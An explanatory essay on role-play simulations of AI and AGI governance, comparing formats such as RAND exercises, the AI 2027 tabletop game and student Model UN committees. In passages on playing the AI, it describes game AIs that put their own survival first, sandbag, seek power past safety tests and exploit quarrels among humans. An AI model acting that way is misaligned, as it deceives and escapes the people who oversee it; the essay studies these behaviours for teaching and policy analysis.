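# Role-play simulations of AI governance: what they teach policy students about negotiating over AGI, and where they mislead

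## What an AI governance simulation is

An AI governance simulation is a role-play about how people might govern advanced AI. Participants play governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system, and decide what each does as the technology advances. Universities, student groups and research organisations run these simulations, many of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, so the organisers of each exercise have to choose their own. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, an account of exercises at the American research organisation RAND, note that some definitions require human-level performance at every intellectual task, while others depend on how quickly a system could become superhuman.

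*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes one session. A dozen people sat around a conference table. Adler played the AI, others played the US President and his chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. The group started from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help to build their own successors and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. A member of the forecast's team ran the session, and each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler began by rolling dice to determine what his character valued. The roll gave him an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose.

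Adler's session was a tabletop exercise, in which a small group talks through a developing scenario and decides, round by round, what the actors they play would do. In a Model UN-style simulation, delegates represent states or organisations, follow formal procedure and have to agree on a text. "Wargame" is the loosest term, covering any exercise in which players' decisions change a simulated conflict or competition, military or otherwise.

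### The parts of an exercise

Play starts from a scenario, which describes the world as the game begins. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028, just after a leading US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. Each player also needs a role brief, a sheet describing whom they represent, what that party wants and what it knows. Organisers usually write the briefs, but in a University of Glasgow negotiation game on energy and climate, students write an assessed briefing paper on the country they represent before the game.

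The rounds that follow can cover very different amounts of time. In the RAND exercise, the second round is set a week after the first. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games of four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. Players negotiated, chose public and private actions, and then heard how the world had changed.

Organisers also release injects, new information such as a mock news report that players must take into account during the game. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe an effective one they used with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials first faced criminals who were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their government had backed. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally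 capable rival with few safety constraints. Its developer had released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to run, so any leverage the officials had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

Adjudication is the procedure for deciding the outcomes of players' moves. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator (the person running the session) decided the result of each action, sometimes using a random number generator. Other organisers use rules, dice or a computer model. The RAND exercise has hardly any adjudication. Its designers write both turns in advance, so players learn that rogue AI agents carried out the first turn's cyberattack, whatever they recommended. That makes the session closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame as defined above.

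The simulation ends with a debrief. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players assess how well they served their roles, say what surprised them and object to rulings they thought wrong. Edward Parson, who designed climate-policy exercises in the 1990s, considers this stage important. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), he treats it as the point when everyone can examine the designers' bias, any player's attempt to tilt the result, and conclusions that go further than the exercise supports.

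### What the parties would negotiate

An AGI negotiation comes down to who may build what, who checks, and who shares the benefits.

Governments might agree to ban, license or jointly build some AI systems. Any such agreement needs a threshold that lawyers can write down, and "AGI" is a poor one while its meaning is disputed. One substitute is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A treaty could set a limit in FLOP even if its signatories disagree about what intelligence is.

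Verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to confirm that the others comply, is harder. Defection means breaking an agreement one has joined, whether secretly or openly. A state that secretly trains a powerful model while its rivals hold back could gain a decisive lead, so how much each party will agree to depends on how confident it is that it would catch the others defecting. Even a government dealing with a company on its own soil may struggle with verification. In the FlowGPT exercise, the European officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

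A party that expects to lose the race has reason to ask for a share of the benefits, or for access to the technology, in return for signing. How much it can get depends on every party's fallback, meaning what that party gets if there is no agreement. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A government that believes it is about to win has an attractive fallback and little reason to concede anything.

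Players can settle these matters unevenly. In one early game at Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. They did something about sharing the benefits, but reached AGI without a reliable way to check whether it was safe. Avin and colleagues reproduce the state of the world the players reached in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but people were mostly content because of a universal basic income and other social services. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

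### From Prussia to AI

Avin and colleagues trace wargames to Prussia in the late 18th century. Officers played them with two armies on a board to learn strategy without fighting a battle. By the late 1800s, the writer Spenser Wilkinson was urging the British army to use them.

The political-military games of the 1950s and 1960s, which RAND analysts helped to pioneer, took place in meeting rooms instead of on a board. Teams played governments in a crisis, while a control team decided the consequences of their moves, played every other actor and introduced surprises. Facilitators of AI exercises do much the same job as the control team. Parson gives a mixed account of the decades after 1960, describing bursts of enthusiasm, some of it excessive, and occasional harsh evaluations of what the games had delivered.

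Model UN developed separately, in classrooms. Students staged model assemblies of the League of Nations in the 1920s, and of the United Nations after 1945, to learn diplomacy by practising it. Climate educators later borrowed the format. Anthrodendum's *Role-playing urgency* (2018) describes World Climate, a role-play of UN climate talks that resembles a Model UN event but adds a fast computer model of climate policy. By 2017 its organisers had registered 800 sessions with more than 35,000 participants in 74 countries, a far larger published record than any AI exercise has.

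The first AI strategy role-plays date from around 2017. Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and his collaborators believed that nobody had yet used the method to study AI futures. For two years their games had almost no structure, so players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. By early 2020 the team had held more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. The project got a name along with a seed grant, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. Policy schools have also taken an interest. In April 2025, staff from the Institute for Security and Technology ran an AI crisis simulation alongside a symposium of the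 Johns Hopkins school of international studies in Washington (*Responding to the Unknown*, 2025).

### Teaching, exploring and testing

People run these exercises to teach the participants, explore possible futures, or test a policy, and often for more than one of these reasons. Avin and colleagues give both training and exploration as purposes of the same game, which is reasonable enough as long as we judge each by its own standard.

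Realism hardly matters for teaching some skills, because a student can learn to draft a clause or spot a trade in an entirely invented dispute, but it matters a great deal if the organiser wants to teach how the politics of AGI works. Parson doubted that exercises could teach decision makers the nature of a complex problem. The blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007) quotes his reasoning from a 1996 book chapter that the design would have to contain insights that are true, important and fairly lasting, and that other factors, which participants may understand better than the designers, do not outweigh in practice. Nobody can yet confirm that a model of AGI politics meets the first of these conditions, that its insights are true.

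Exploration succeeds if play reveals a possibility that people had overlooked and that holds up when checked afterwards. One run can be enough. Parson retells a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which military planners were playing through a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. One of them realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can burn. The discovery was useful and anyone could check it outside the game, but it didn't show how a real war in Iran would go or whether the planners had become better at their jobs.

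A policy test is the most demanding of all. It requires external validity, the degree to which what happens in an exercise holds outside it, and repetition, with similar players facing the same scenario with and without the policy. Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times, adjusting both the scenario and the players' options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials. These choices are sensible for exploration but would ruin a test. Smith and colleagues do not claim to have run one, and they leave judgements about the best policies until they have many more runs to compare. Even then, they would know how people respond to the scenario, but not necessarily whether a given response would work.

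Suppose a class negotiates a limit on training compute and every delegation signs. The students may have learned to bargain, and they may also have come up with an inspection clause that no expert had considered. But their agreement isn't evidence that the Chinese or US government would sign, and if the inspectors caught every violation, it was because the facilitator decided that they would.

Mixing up these standards has had serious consequences. Parson cites a US Air Force wargame whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively against military targets to force concessions from the Soviet Union without setting off a general nuclear war. The director based this conclusion about the Soviet leadership on how the players behaved.

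*A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) reports a three-day trial in which 25 participants played the senior leadership of the European Union, Russia, China and the United States at climate conferences set in 2005 and 2020. Parson wanted the exercise to produce overlooked options and fresh arguments. He expressly ruled out using it to teach negotiation, predict the future, advocate a policy or test hypotheses. His caution about teaching looks wise given the results of a later exercise on European climate policy. *Learning through games?*, the organisers' evaluation of that exercise, compared diagrams of participants' ideas before and after play and found only limited evidence that the policymakers and experts had learned anything.

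Players' enthusiasm does not prove that a simulation's lessons are sound. Most of the players in the early Cambridge games wanted to play again, but Parson warns that any skilfully run exercise will be vivid and absorbing, and that vividness makes people too sure of the lessons they draw.

### When role-play suits a problem

Role-play is expensive and produces messy results, so it makes sense only for certain problems. Avin and colleagues list five conditions for using it. They take three from Parson: outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, are that large changes are likely and that the decision makers are in conflict.

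An AGI negotiation involves interacting decisions. If one state honours a compute ceiling and its rival ignores it, the first state may be worse off than with no ceiling, so neither can choose well without considering what the other will do. The options are also unclear. RAND's players wanted to shut down the machines that rogue AI agents might have infected, then realised they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. One agency could not have managed it alone, and the players repeatedly brought up the private companies that build and operate such systems, some of them abroad.

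AGI less clearly meets the condition of large change. It would transform a great deal if it arrived soon, but experts disagree about when it will arrive, and Avin and colleagues concede that they sped up their timeline partly to make the game more dramatic. Most AGI exercises meet the condition because their designers wrote large change into the scenario.

Conflict is easy to find between the United States and China and among companies. Armstrong's condition concerns this friction, which pushes players towards moves that a lone analyst would not think of. But the parties' interests also overlap, since none of them gains from a catastrophic accident. In the Cambridge games, players reached safety agreements more readily once they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

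The method therefore fits, although one of the conditions is met largely by stipulation. This is a reason to prefer role-play to a single expert's guess, but not nearly enough reason to believe the results. Unclear options and unprecedented change make AGI a good subject for role-play, but they also leave the facilitator guessing. A facilitator who has to rule on whether a compute ceiling delayed AGI by six months or six years has nothing comparable to the climate model that the organisers of World Climate can consult to see what a pledge would do.

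## Model UN-style committees and tabletop exercises compared

The format partly determines how much a facilitator has to guess. A Model UN-style committee ends when delegates vote on a text, so nobody has to rule on what effect a compute ceiling would have once adopted. In a tabletop exercise, the story continues after each decision, and the facilitator has to decide what happens next.

### From position paper to vote

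In Simuvaction on AI (2026), university students simulate a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. They play government leaders, lobbyists and journalists, and must adopt recommendations that reflect every party's interests. Students can take part only if a faculty member selects and mentors them.

The organisers scheduled online lectures from 12 January to 23 February. From mid-February, each team gave itself a name, a banner and a logo, researched the organisation it represented, met a professional in the field and drafted the organisation's position paper. The teams were due in Versailles in late March for two days of negotiation exercises, then a day of simulation and a day-long symposium. The organisers also planned a seminar in April where students would reflect on what they had learned. The programme for Simuvaction on AI (2025), at Université Laval in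 Québec, had the same steps except the seminar.

That is a lot of preparation for one day of full simulation. The subject is the ethical development of AI, not AGI, and one former participant says she developed expertise in using AI to address health inequities. The format would probably carry over to AGI, but Simuvaction provides no evidence of how students handle that subject.

The University of Glasgow's *Simulating international climate and energy negotiations* describes a much shorter exercise. Andrew Judge and Kelly Kollman run it in about four hours for 80 to 100 undergraduates from two courses. Beforehand, the students write the briefing papers mentioned earlier, and each country group meets to settle its strategy. Judge and Kollman have adapted the game to AI and to trade, but the rules they set out are for the original climate version.

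In each of at least two rounds, students negotiate in parallel on separate topics, such as emissions, climate finance and the phase-out of fossil fuels, and amend a shared text for each. Every group must send one person to each negotiation, and its members can meet other groups privately to look for side-deals. An indicative vote at the end of each round shows which groups could support the agreement. Students know from the start that the final vote requires consensus, so they have to plan for the possibility that a single group will block the agreement.

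The lecturers mostly play UN officials who set the agenda, but sometimes they become news anchors and interrupt with bulletins about the lack of progress. They recommend a "god clause", a rule that lets staff change anything at any time, because students will find ways around the rules. Staff can therefore steer the negotiation, but they don't have to decide what an agreement would do to the climate. Afterwards the lecturers drop their roles and lead a discussion of how the students played. They advise other teachers to schedule more time for this than seems necessary.

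Some student conferences address advanced AI directly. VAMUN's *ChatGPTreaties* is a Model UN committee on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Its two topics are setting alignment standards after a breach of government AI security and responding to an open-source AGI. Alignment standards are rules for making sure an AI pursues the goals its makers intend. Since anyone could already run the open-source AGI, delegates can debate how to control its use but not whether to build it.

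Two fourth-year students at the University of Virginia lead the committee. One of them works on AI research and links in his biography to *AI 2027*, the forecast behind Adler's tabletop session. A student who hears similar timelines at both kinds of event should therefore not assume that they come from independent sources.

### From scenario to after-action report

Adler played in an exercise built by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Players need very little preparation. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance recommends only that players in its local run read the forecast. Players take the roles of the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome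 is uncertain.

The Montréal session lasts three to four hours. Each 30-minute turn represents one to three months, so a session has at most eight turns and covers no more than two years. Players have no text to agree on. They are told to act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants. A Model UN delegate should defend a position well, but a player in this exercise who thinks the real president would be indecisive should play the president that way.

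*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a recruitment post for the project, reports positive reviews and says players have found the exercise useful for working out how they expect AI to develop. This is the organisers' own account, and they give no measurements. They want millions of people to play an online version in which language models could take the other roles, so that no facilitator is needed. According to a listing by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, more than 200 people attended the original exercise.

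Student groups have also made their own versions. *AGI development role playing game* explains how to run one for 8 to 20 players, based on a session of Intelligence Rising, the Cambridge game. The organisers divide players into four groups and give each group secret goals, resources and weaknesses. There are five rounds, each representing three years, so a single round covers more time than a whole Montréal session. A government with three years between decisions can set up an inspectorate and train its staff, whereas one with a month can do little more than react. By choosing the length of a turn, organisers therefore determine much of what players will conclude about whether institutions can keep up.

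The RAND exercise is shorter still. Smith and colleagues kept it to two hours with no preparation so that they could repeat it with many different groups. Between 10 and 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefs the group on the crisis, which begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players keep the interests of their office in mind but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. At the end they review their first responses and, in some runs, consider what the government could have done beforehand.

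Participants in this exercise don't write anything together. Notetakers record the questions the discussion depended on and the capabilities and plans that players asked for. They also record what the discussion implied, which leaves room for interpretation. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, while Smith and colleagues cover four.

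Governments have taken part in similar sessions. Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time play cabinet members, in a programme that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Québec research institute Mila. The officials spent part of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no threshold agreed in advance.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has also held an AI tabletop exercise. In *Thoughts*, his notes as a participant, Lucas calls the exercise valuable and well run but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to discuss usefully. He wanted to know what information each party lacked and why it would take part. A good role brief in a negotiation exercise answers those questions before play begins.

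### Exercises that mix the two

In April 2025, students in Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative worked with the university's Model UN club to design a half-day crisis simulation for faculty to play, reversing the usual roles. According to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, the players represented governments, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and other organisations. The students sent them mock press releases and intelligence reports as the crisis grew, and everyone discussed the results at the end. The students may well have learned more than the faculty, since they had to work out a plausible chain of events and write the documents.

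A megagame has more players than a normal tabletop exercise, and they usually work in competing teams. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes one that 30 students, faculty and staff played in December 2024. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, and two people played alone, as an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. The teams started with unequal resources and played nine rounds in three hours. When the game master announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic, teams could no longer send their representatives across the room.

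Players described the game as chaotic, which the organisers consider a strength. One player remarked on how easily morals slide when there are material goals to reach. The organisers had given the teams budgets and objectives, and players tend to pursue whatever a game rewards, so the remark may be only weak evidence about AI companies.

CFR Education, which produces teaching material for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, offers a simpler case that a teacher can run in class. Students read about AI and its regulation, then meet as the US National Security Council to advise the president on whether to seek an international regime for AI, regulate at the federal level, or limit regulation. The case sets out the drawbacks of each option, including the risk that international talks would move too slowly. But every student is on the American side, so a class can recommend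 international talks without having to negotiate with foreign delegates.

### The formats side by side

| | Simuvaction on AI | University of Glasgow game | AI Futures exercise, run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance | RAND exercise, from Smith and colleagues | Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences megagame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach international negotiation on AI ethics | Apply course material and show why collective decisions are hard | Play out the most plausible future | Find gaps in US crisis preparation | Explore AI ethics through competing interests |
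| Participants | University students, with faculty mentors | 80–100 undergraduates | One or more people for each main actor | 10–16 officials and analysts | 30 students, faculty and staff |
| Length | Eight weeks, with one day of full simulation | About four hours, plus a briefing paper | Three to four hours | Two hours | Three hours |
| Rules | Teams defend a position and adopt recommendations | At least two rounds, with a veto for every group | Free action in turns of one to three months | Discussion over two prewritten turns | Nine rounds with unequal resources |
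| Who judges | Delegates decide what to adopt | Groups decide by consensus | Facilitator, sometimes with dice | Nobody rules on moves | Game master runs world events |
| Product | Joint recommendations | An agreement or a failed vote | A history of how AI developed | After-action report | Interviews with players |
| Main cost | Travel, teaching time and a week away | Staff time and a very large room | A skilled facilitator for half a day | Facilitator, expert briefer and notetakers | Game master, materials and preparation |
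| Skill it practises | Defending a brief while finding common ground | Trading and drafting under a veto | Anticipating rivals as circumstances change | Diagnosing a crisis from partial information | Dealing with many parties at once |

Most of the expense is people's time, though Simuvaction also seeks sponsorships of €500 to €10,000. A sponsor who pays €5,000 may enter up to two players on the day of the simulation, and one who pays €10,000 may enter up to three. A company with a stake in AI rules could therefore buy seats in a negotiation about them. This is realistic in some ways, but students should know which players were entered by sponsors.

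### A company says it is close to AGI

Suppose an AI company tells its government that it expects to have AGI within six months. Nobody outside the company can confirm this.

A class using the Glasgow rules could split the problem into three negotiations: what the company must disclose, whether it may continue training, and who will have access to the finished system. Students playing Brazil would bring a paper on Brazilian AI policy and would hold a veto. If the draft restricted training but offered Brazil nothing, they could object at the first indicative vote, and the American and Chinese delegations would have to offer Brazil something or lose the agreement. The students would also discover how much depends on wording, since delegations could accept a duty to report a system that is "near AGI" without settling who decides what "near" means.

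The same rules would hide the deadline, because delegates could argue over one sentence all afternoon while nothing changed at the company. Countries negotiate in the Glasgow game, so the company's managers could not mislead anyone or threaten to move abroad unless the lecturers added a role for the company. The delegates would also tend to accept the company's claim, since the agenda depends on it. The veto might also lead them to overestimate Brazil's influence, because outside the classroom the United States could leave the talks and make a deal with fewer countries.

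In the AI Futures exercise, the company's leadership and its safety team are separate roles, and they might disagree about whether to tell the government. If the company kept quiet for one turn, up to three months would pass. The player for China might hear a rumour and have to decide whether to believe it. By the time the US government had asked for an inspection and the facilitator had ruled on how long that took, the system might be finished. Players would see how the order of events changes what each side can demand, which is hard to show when everyone is editing the same document.

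Students would probably learn less about agreement from a tabletop exercise. The facilitator speaks for every country that nobody plays, including Brazil. Two players can agree to a "pause" without finding out that one means halting all training and the other means delaying a product release. The company's claim is also safer to believe than it looks, because AI abilities in Adler's session advanced, he reports, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players who know this have little reason to prepare for a company that exaggerates to attract investors or frighten a rival.

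The Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise on a similar problem at the Johns Hopkins symposium. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, and later saw signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese AGI. The teams had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and how strongly to respond. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that no plan or manual existed for any of these events. He may be right, but this is a single remark that the organisers chose to publish.

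RAND's players had a similar difficulty with uncertain facts, and the consequences were larger. If China was behind the cyberattack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not pursue both responses, and this conflict would not have come up if the organisers had opened with an agreed account of the attack, as the background paper for a Model UN committee often does.

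The European officials thought they needed international cooperation but found negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun, which is a good argument for holding the committee first. A course with time for two sessions could have students draft an agreement in the first, then play out the company's announcement under that agreement in the second. If the agreement gives inspectors 90 days to arrive and the company finishes in 60, the students will have found a flaw in their draft.

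### Which kind of game a class can claim to run

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, separates educational games from research games and divides the educational ones into four kinds: mini-games, role-playing games, structured games and long series of games. Nearly all the classroom exercises on AI are role-playing games.

A mini-game takes 10 to 15 minutes and often involves two players and a single decision. Bartels gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The teacher controls the rules and the options, so students learn little beyond the concept the teacher built into the game. The CFR case has a similarly short list of options, but its subject is far broader and students must weigh several interests, which puts it closer to role-play.

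In a role-playing game, many people with different goals and limits work on a shared problem. Bartels considers this format ideal for experienced students from different specialties, because players draw on what they already know. But the teacher cannot listen to every conversation, and players may come away with false beliefs that the experience has strongly reinforced. Bartels therefore thinks these games may be less useful for inexperienced groups, and recommends follow-up work to correct mistakes and assess learning.

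Her warning applies fairly strongly to AGI, because undergraduates have little experience of AI policy and their lecturer often has no settled answer to correct them with.

Structured games have more detailed rules, often with a board, cards or a computer, so that players can experience how a system works. They take much longer to build and test. Bartels warns that players will learn the wrong lessons if the rules model the system badly. The Amsterdam megagame is partly structured, with unequal resources and cards, as is the board-game version of Intelligence Rising. Designers can reasonably write rules for things they understand, such as how a government passes a budget. Rules for how quickly AI will improve, or how much a safety team can slow it down, would look equally authoritative to a student but would mostly be guesses.

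The fourth kind is a series of games that produces new ideas for policy or strategy. Advocates of wargaming often cite the US Naval War College, where officers' games between the world wars influenced tactics in the Pacific war. Bartels points out that this took decades. Researchers ran the games many times, varied the scenario, roles and rules, and analysed the results between runs. RAND's programme on AGI has some of these features, including a permanent staff and repeated scenarios. A one-afternoon class has none of them, even if it produces an excellent idea.

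A university could work towards such a series by running the same exercise every year, changing one thing at a time and keeping records, but it should still expect modest results. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels tells officials who commission games that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. "How should the world govern AGI?" is a very broad question. A class would do better to ask whether delegations that reject inspectors one year accept them the next, when the brief offers access to advanced chips in return.

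## Roles, briefings and assumptions about AI

An offer of chips written into a brief can change a delegation's vote, because players bargain with whatever the designer has given them. Before anyone speaks, the designer chooses the parties, decides what each one wants and knows, sets a date for AGI and defines winning. Students can easily mistake one of these choices for a finding about international politics.

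### What the designer settles

The designer first decides which parties to include. In 2020, Avin and colleagues described an eight-player version of Intelligence Rising with China's president and defence minister, the US president and defence secretary, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Tencent and Alphabet. In that game, two governments and two companies can reach an agreement with no other party present to object. RAND seats all its players on a single US committee. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario with the same arrangement. The players can debate what China would accept, but they never negotiate with a Chinese delegation that could refuse.

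Briefings also set the parties' aims. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, wrote short role cards for a retreat game based on *AI 2027*. The US player wins by maintaining the American lead in AI, keeping the country stable and preventing anyone else, including American AI companies, from gaining unchecked power. The Chinese player wins by closing the gap in computing power, becoming strategically independent and avoiding being shut out by US export controls. The leading AI company has to avoid building something it can't control, but this danger isn't on either government's card, so the two governments would be following their cards if they raced each other.

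Designers also control what each party knows. Teams in the eight-player game can do research publicly or privately, so a player who sees little activity from a rival has to guess whether the rival has stopped or is working privately. Information that everyone shares can matter just as much. RAND's designers choose scenarios that are both a national crisis and a step towards a future transformed by AI, which leaves little room for players who expect the technology to disappoint.

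The sooner AGI is due, the less the parties can do to change their position. A government that is behind can build chip factories if it has ten years, but if it has nine months, it has to bargain with what it already has.

Finally, the designer decides what counts as winning. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a blog post by someone planning such a game, discusses a rule that everyone else loses if the AI achieves its goal, which gives the human players a reason to contain the AI while still sabotaging one another. It also discusses having no winning conditions, which this designer finds more scientific but less satisfying to play. Avin and colleagues told players to work towards the world their role would want, within real-world constraints. They also suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening, so a full game will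 include several unlikely actions.

Organisers need players to accept the roles and assumptions they are given. The Hoover Institution (2023) asked participants in a simulated US–China crisis to respect the game's structure even where it seemed "counterintuitive or unrealistic". Few games would finish without this cooperation, but it means that a student who spots a false assumption has to play on as if it were true and wait until the debrief to raise it.

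### A sample role brief

Here is an invented brief for an exercise that defines AGI as an AI able to do any job a remote employee can do.

**Delegation of the United States**

- Goals: Get as many points as you can. The benefits of AGI are worth 100 points in total. If people lose control of the system, every country gets 0.
- Private information: Your scientists put the chance of losing control at 5% if your leading company continues at its present speed.
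- Red lines: Do not hand over the model's weights. Do not admit Chinese inspectors unless China admits yours.
- Fallback: Without an agreement, your company will reach AGI in nine months. If it keeps control, you get 90 points and China gets 10.

The Chinese delegation has a similar brief, and its scientists also estimate the risk at 5%. Both sides know that a joint project with inspections would remove the risk. The project's delay and administration would reduce the total by 10 points, leaving 90 to divide.

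No division of those 90 points can satisfy both sides. The American fallback is worth 95% of 90, or 85.5 points, and the Chinese fallback is worth 95% of 10, or 9.5. The two sides therefore need 95 points between them. Even excellent negotiators will fail to reach a deal, and a lecturer who hasn't done the arithmetic may blame mistrust.

If the estimate in the American brief is raised from 5% to 30%, the American fallback falls to 63 points. China still needs 9.5, so the two sides need 72.5 between them and have 17.5 left to bargain over. China could get up to 27 points. The American delegation has good reason to hide its scientists' estimate, because a Chinese delegation that learned of it would hold out for more.

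If the designer makes the same change in the Chinese brief instead, China will settle for 7 points, but the United States still wants 85.5, and the total of 92.5 is still too high. China's alarm doesn't help because China had so little to give up.

Real governments don't add up points, and a red line can block a deal that the point totals would allow. If the American brief ruled out Chinese inspectors, for example, no Chinese concession could make a joint project possible.

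Someone who played in two sessions of the AI Futures exercise reported that the humans won easily in one and the AIs won easily in the other. In the session the humans won, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and China's fallback was so poor that it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the session the AIs won, China was the worried and competent government, but it had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to compromise. These are only two sessions, and one of the organisers thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly, so the difference may not be due to the briefs alone.

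### Playing the AI

In the AI Futures exercise, one player takes the role of the AI and draws its goals at random. The goals may be aligned with its makers' intentions, misaligned, or mixed, as they were when Adler played the AI.

Choosing the AI's goals at random keeps the other players unsure whether it is hostile. If it always were, they would know to shut it down as soon as they could. Having a person play the AI can also produce behavior that a designer writing a script might not have thought of. In one session, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which horrified the Western players. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been ensuring a smooth transition. In another session, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to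 build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them.

The designers still have to guess the odds that an advanced AI is misaligned, because nobody knows them. Students therefore can't estimate the danger by counting how many games the AI wins.

Adler raises a more basic problem, which is that he isn't a superintelligence, so he expected his plans to be worse than anything a real one could come up with. If he finds a way to exploit a quarrel between the White House and an AI company, a more capable system could presumably find it too, but if he fails, the other players have learned very little about whether they would be safe. A facilitator can compensate by ruling that the AI's attempts at persuasion succeed, but then the AI is powerful only because the facilitator assumed it would be. The person who played in both sessions described above saw the AIs use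 any conflict between humans to advance their goals, but wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive.

A comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes having an online crowd play the AI, to make it smarter than a single player. A crowd would produce more plans, and faster, but only plans that people can think of. Its members would also have to agree on the AI's goals.

Students can learn some things from the AI role even if its player isn't brilliant. In the session with the worried Chinese government, the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which those limits already ruled out. A student who has seen this can better question the tests that an agreement would require. A power struggle also broke out at an American AI company, where it mattered who physically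 controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. That could prompt a delegate to propose a clause on who may change those instructions.

### Playing someone else's government

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors. American players were also poor at switching between playing presidents of the two parties. If a game includes an election, the new president may therefore behave much like the old one, and students may conclude that elections make little difference to AI policy.

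Players know some roles much better than others. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what the US president cares about and can do, but not of what technology executives or heads of AI labs care about and can do. This is a serious weakness in a game about AGI, where those people make many of the important decisions.

A player who doesn't know how an adversary thinks will probably assume the adversary reasons as they do, a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts by imagining themselves in the other person's position. Experts and novices both did very badly. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately.

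Avin and colleagues explain the difference by how hard it is for one person to think through how several parties with different goals will interact. Role-play makes that easier by giving each party its own player, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. If the student playing China wrongly believes that Beijing cares only about catching up, the other delegations will respond to that belief and may leave more confident in it than when they arrived.

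Roles also affect how people read evidence. Avin and colleagues cite two studies on this. Linda Babcock and colleagues found that role-players interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on the side they had been given. Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck gave people identical data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role each person was acting out. Real officials probably have the same bias, so it may make a game more realistic. A lecturer could show students the bias by having them estimate how far the Chinese companies are behind before and after they receive their roles, then compare the two answers in the debrief.

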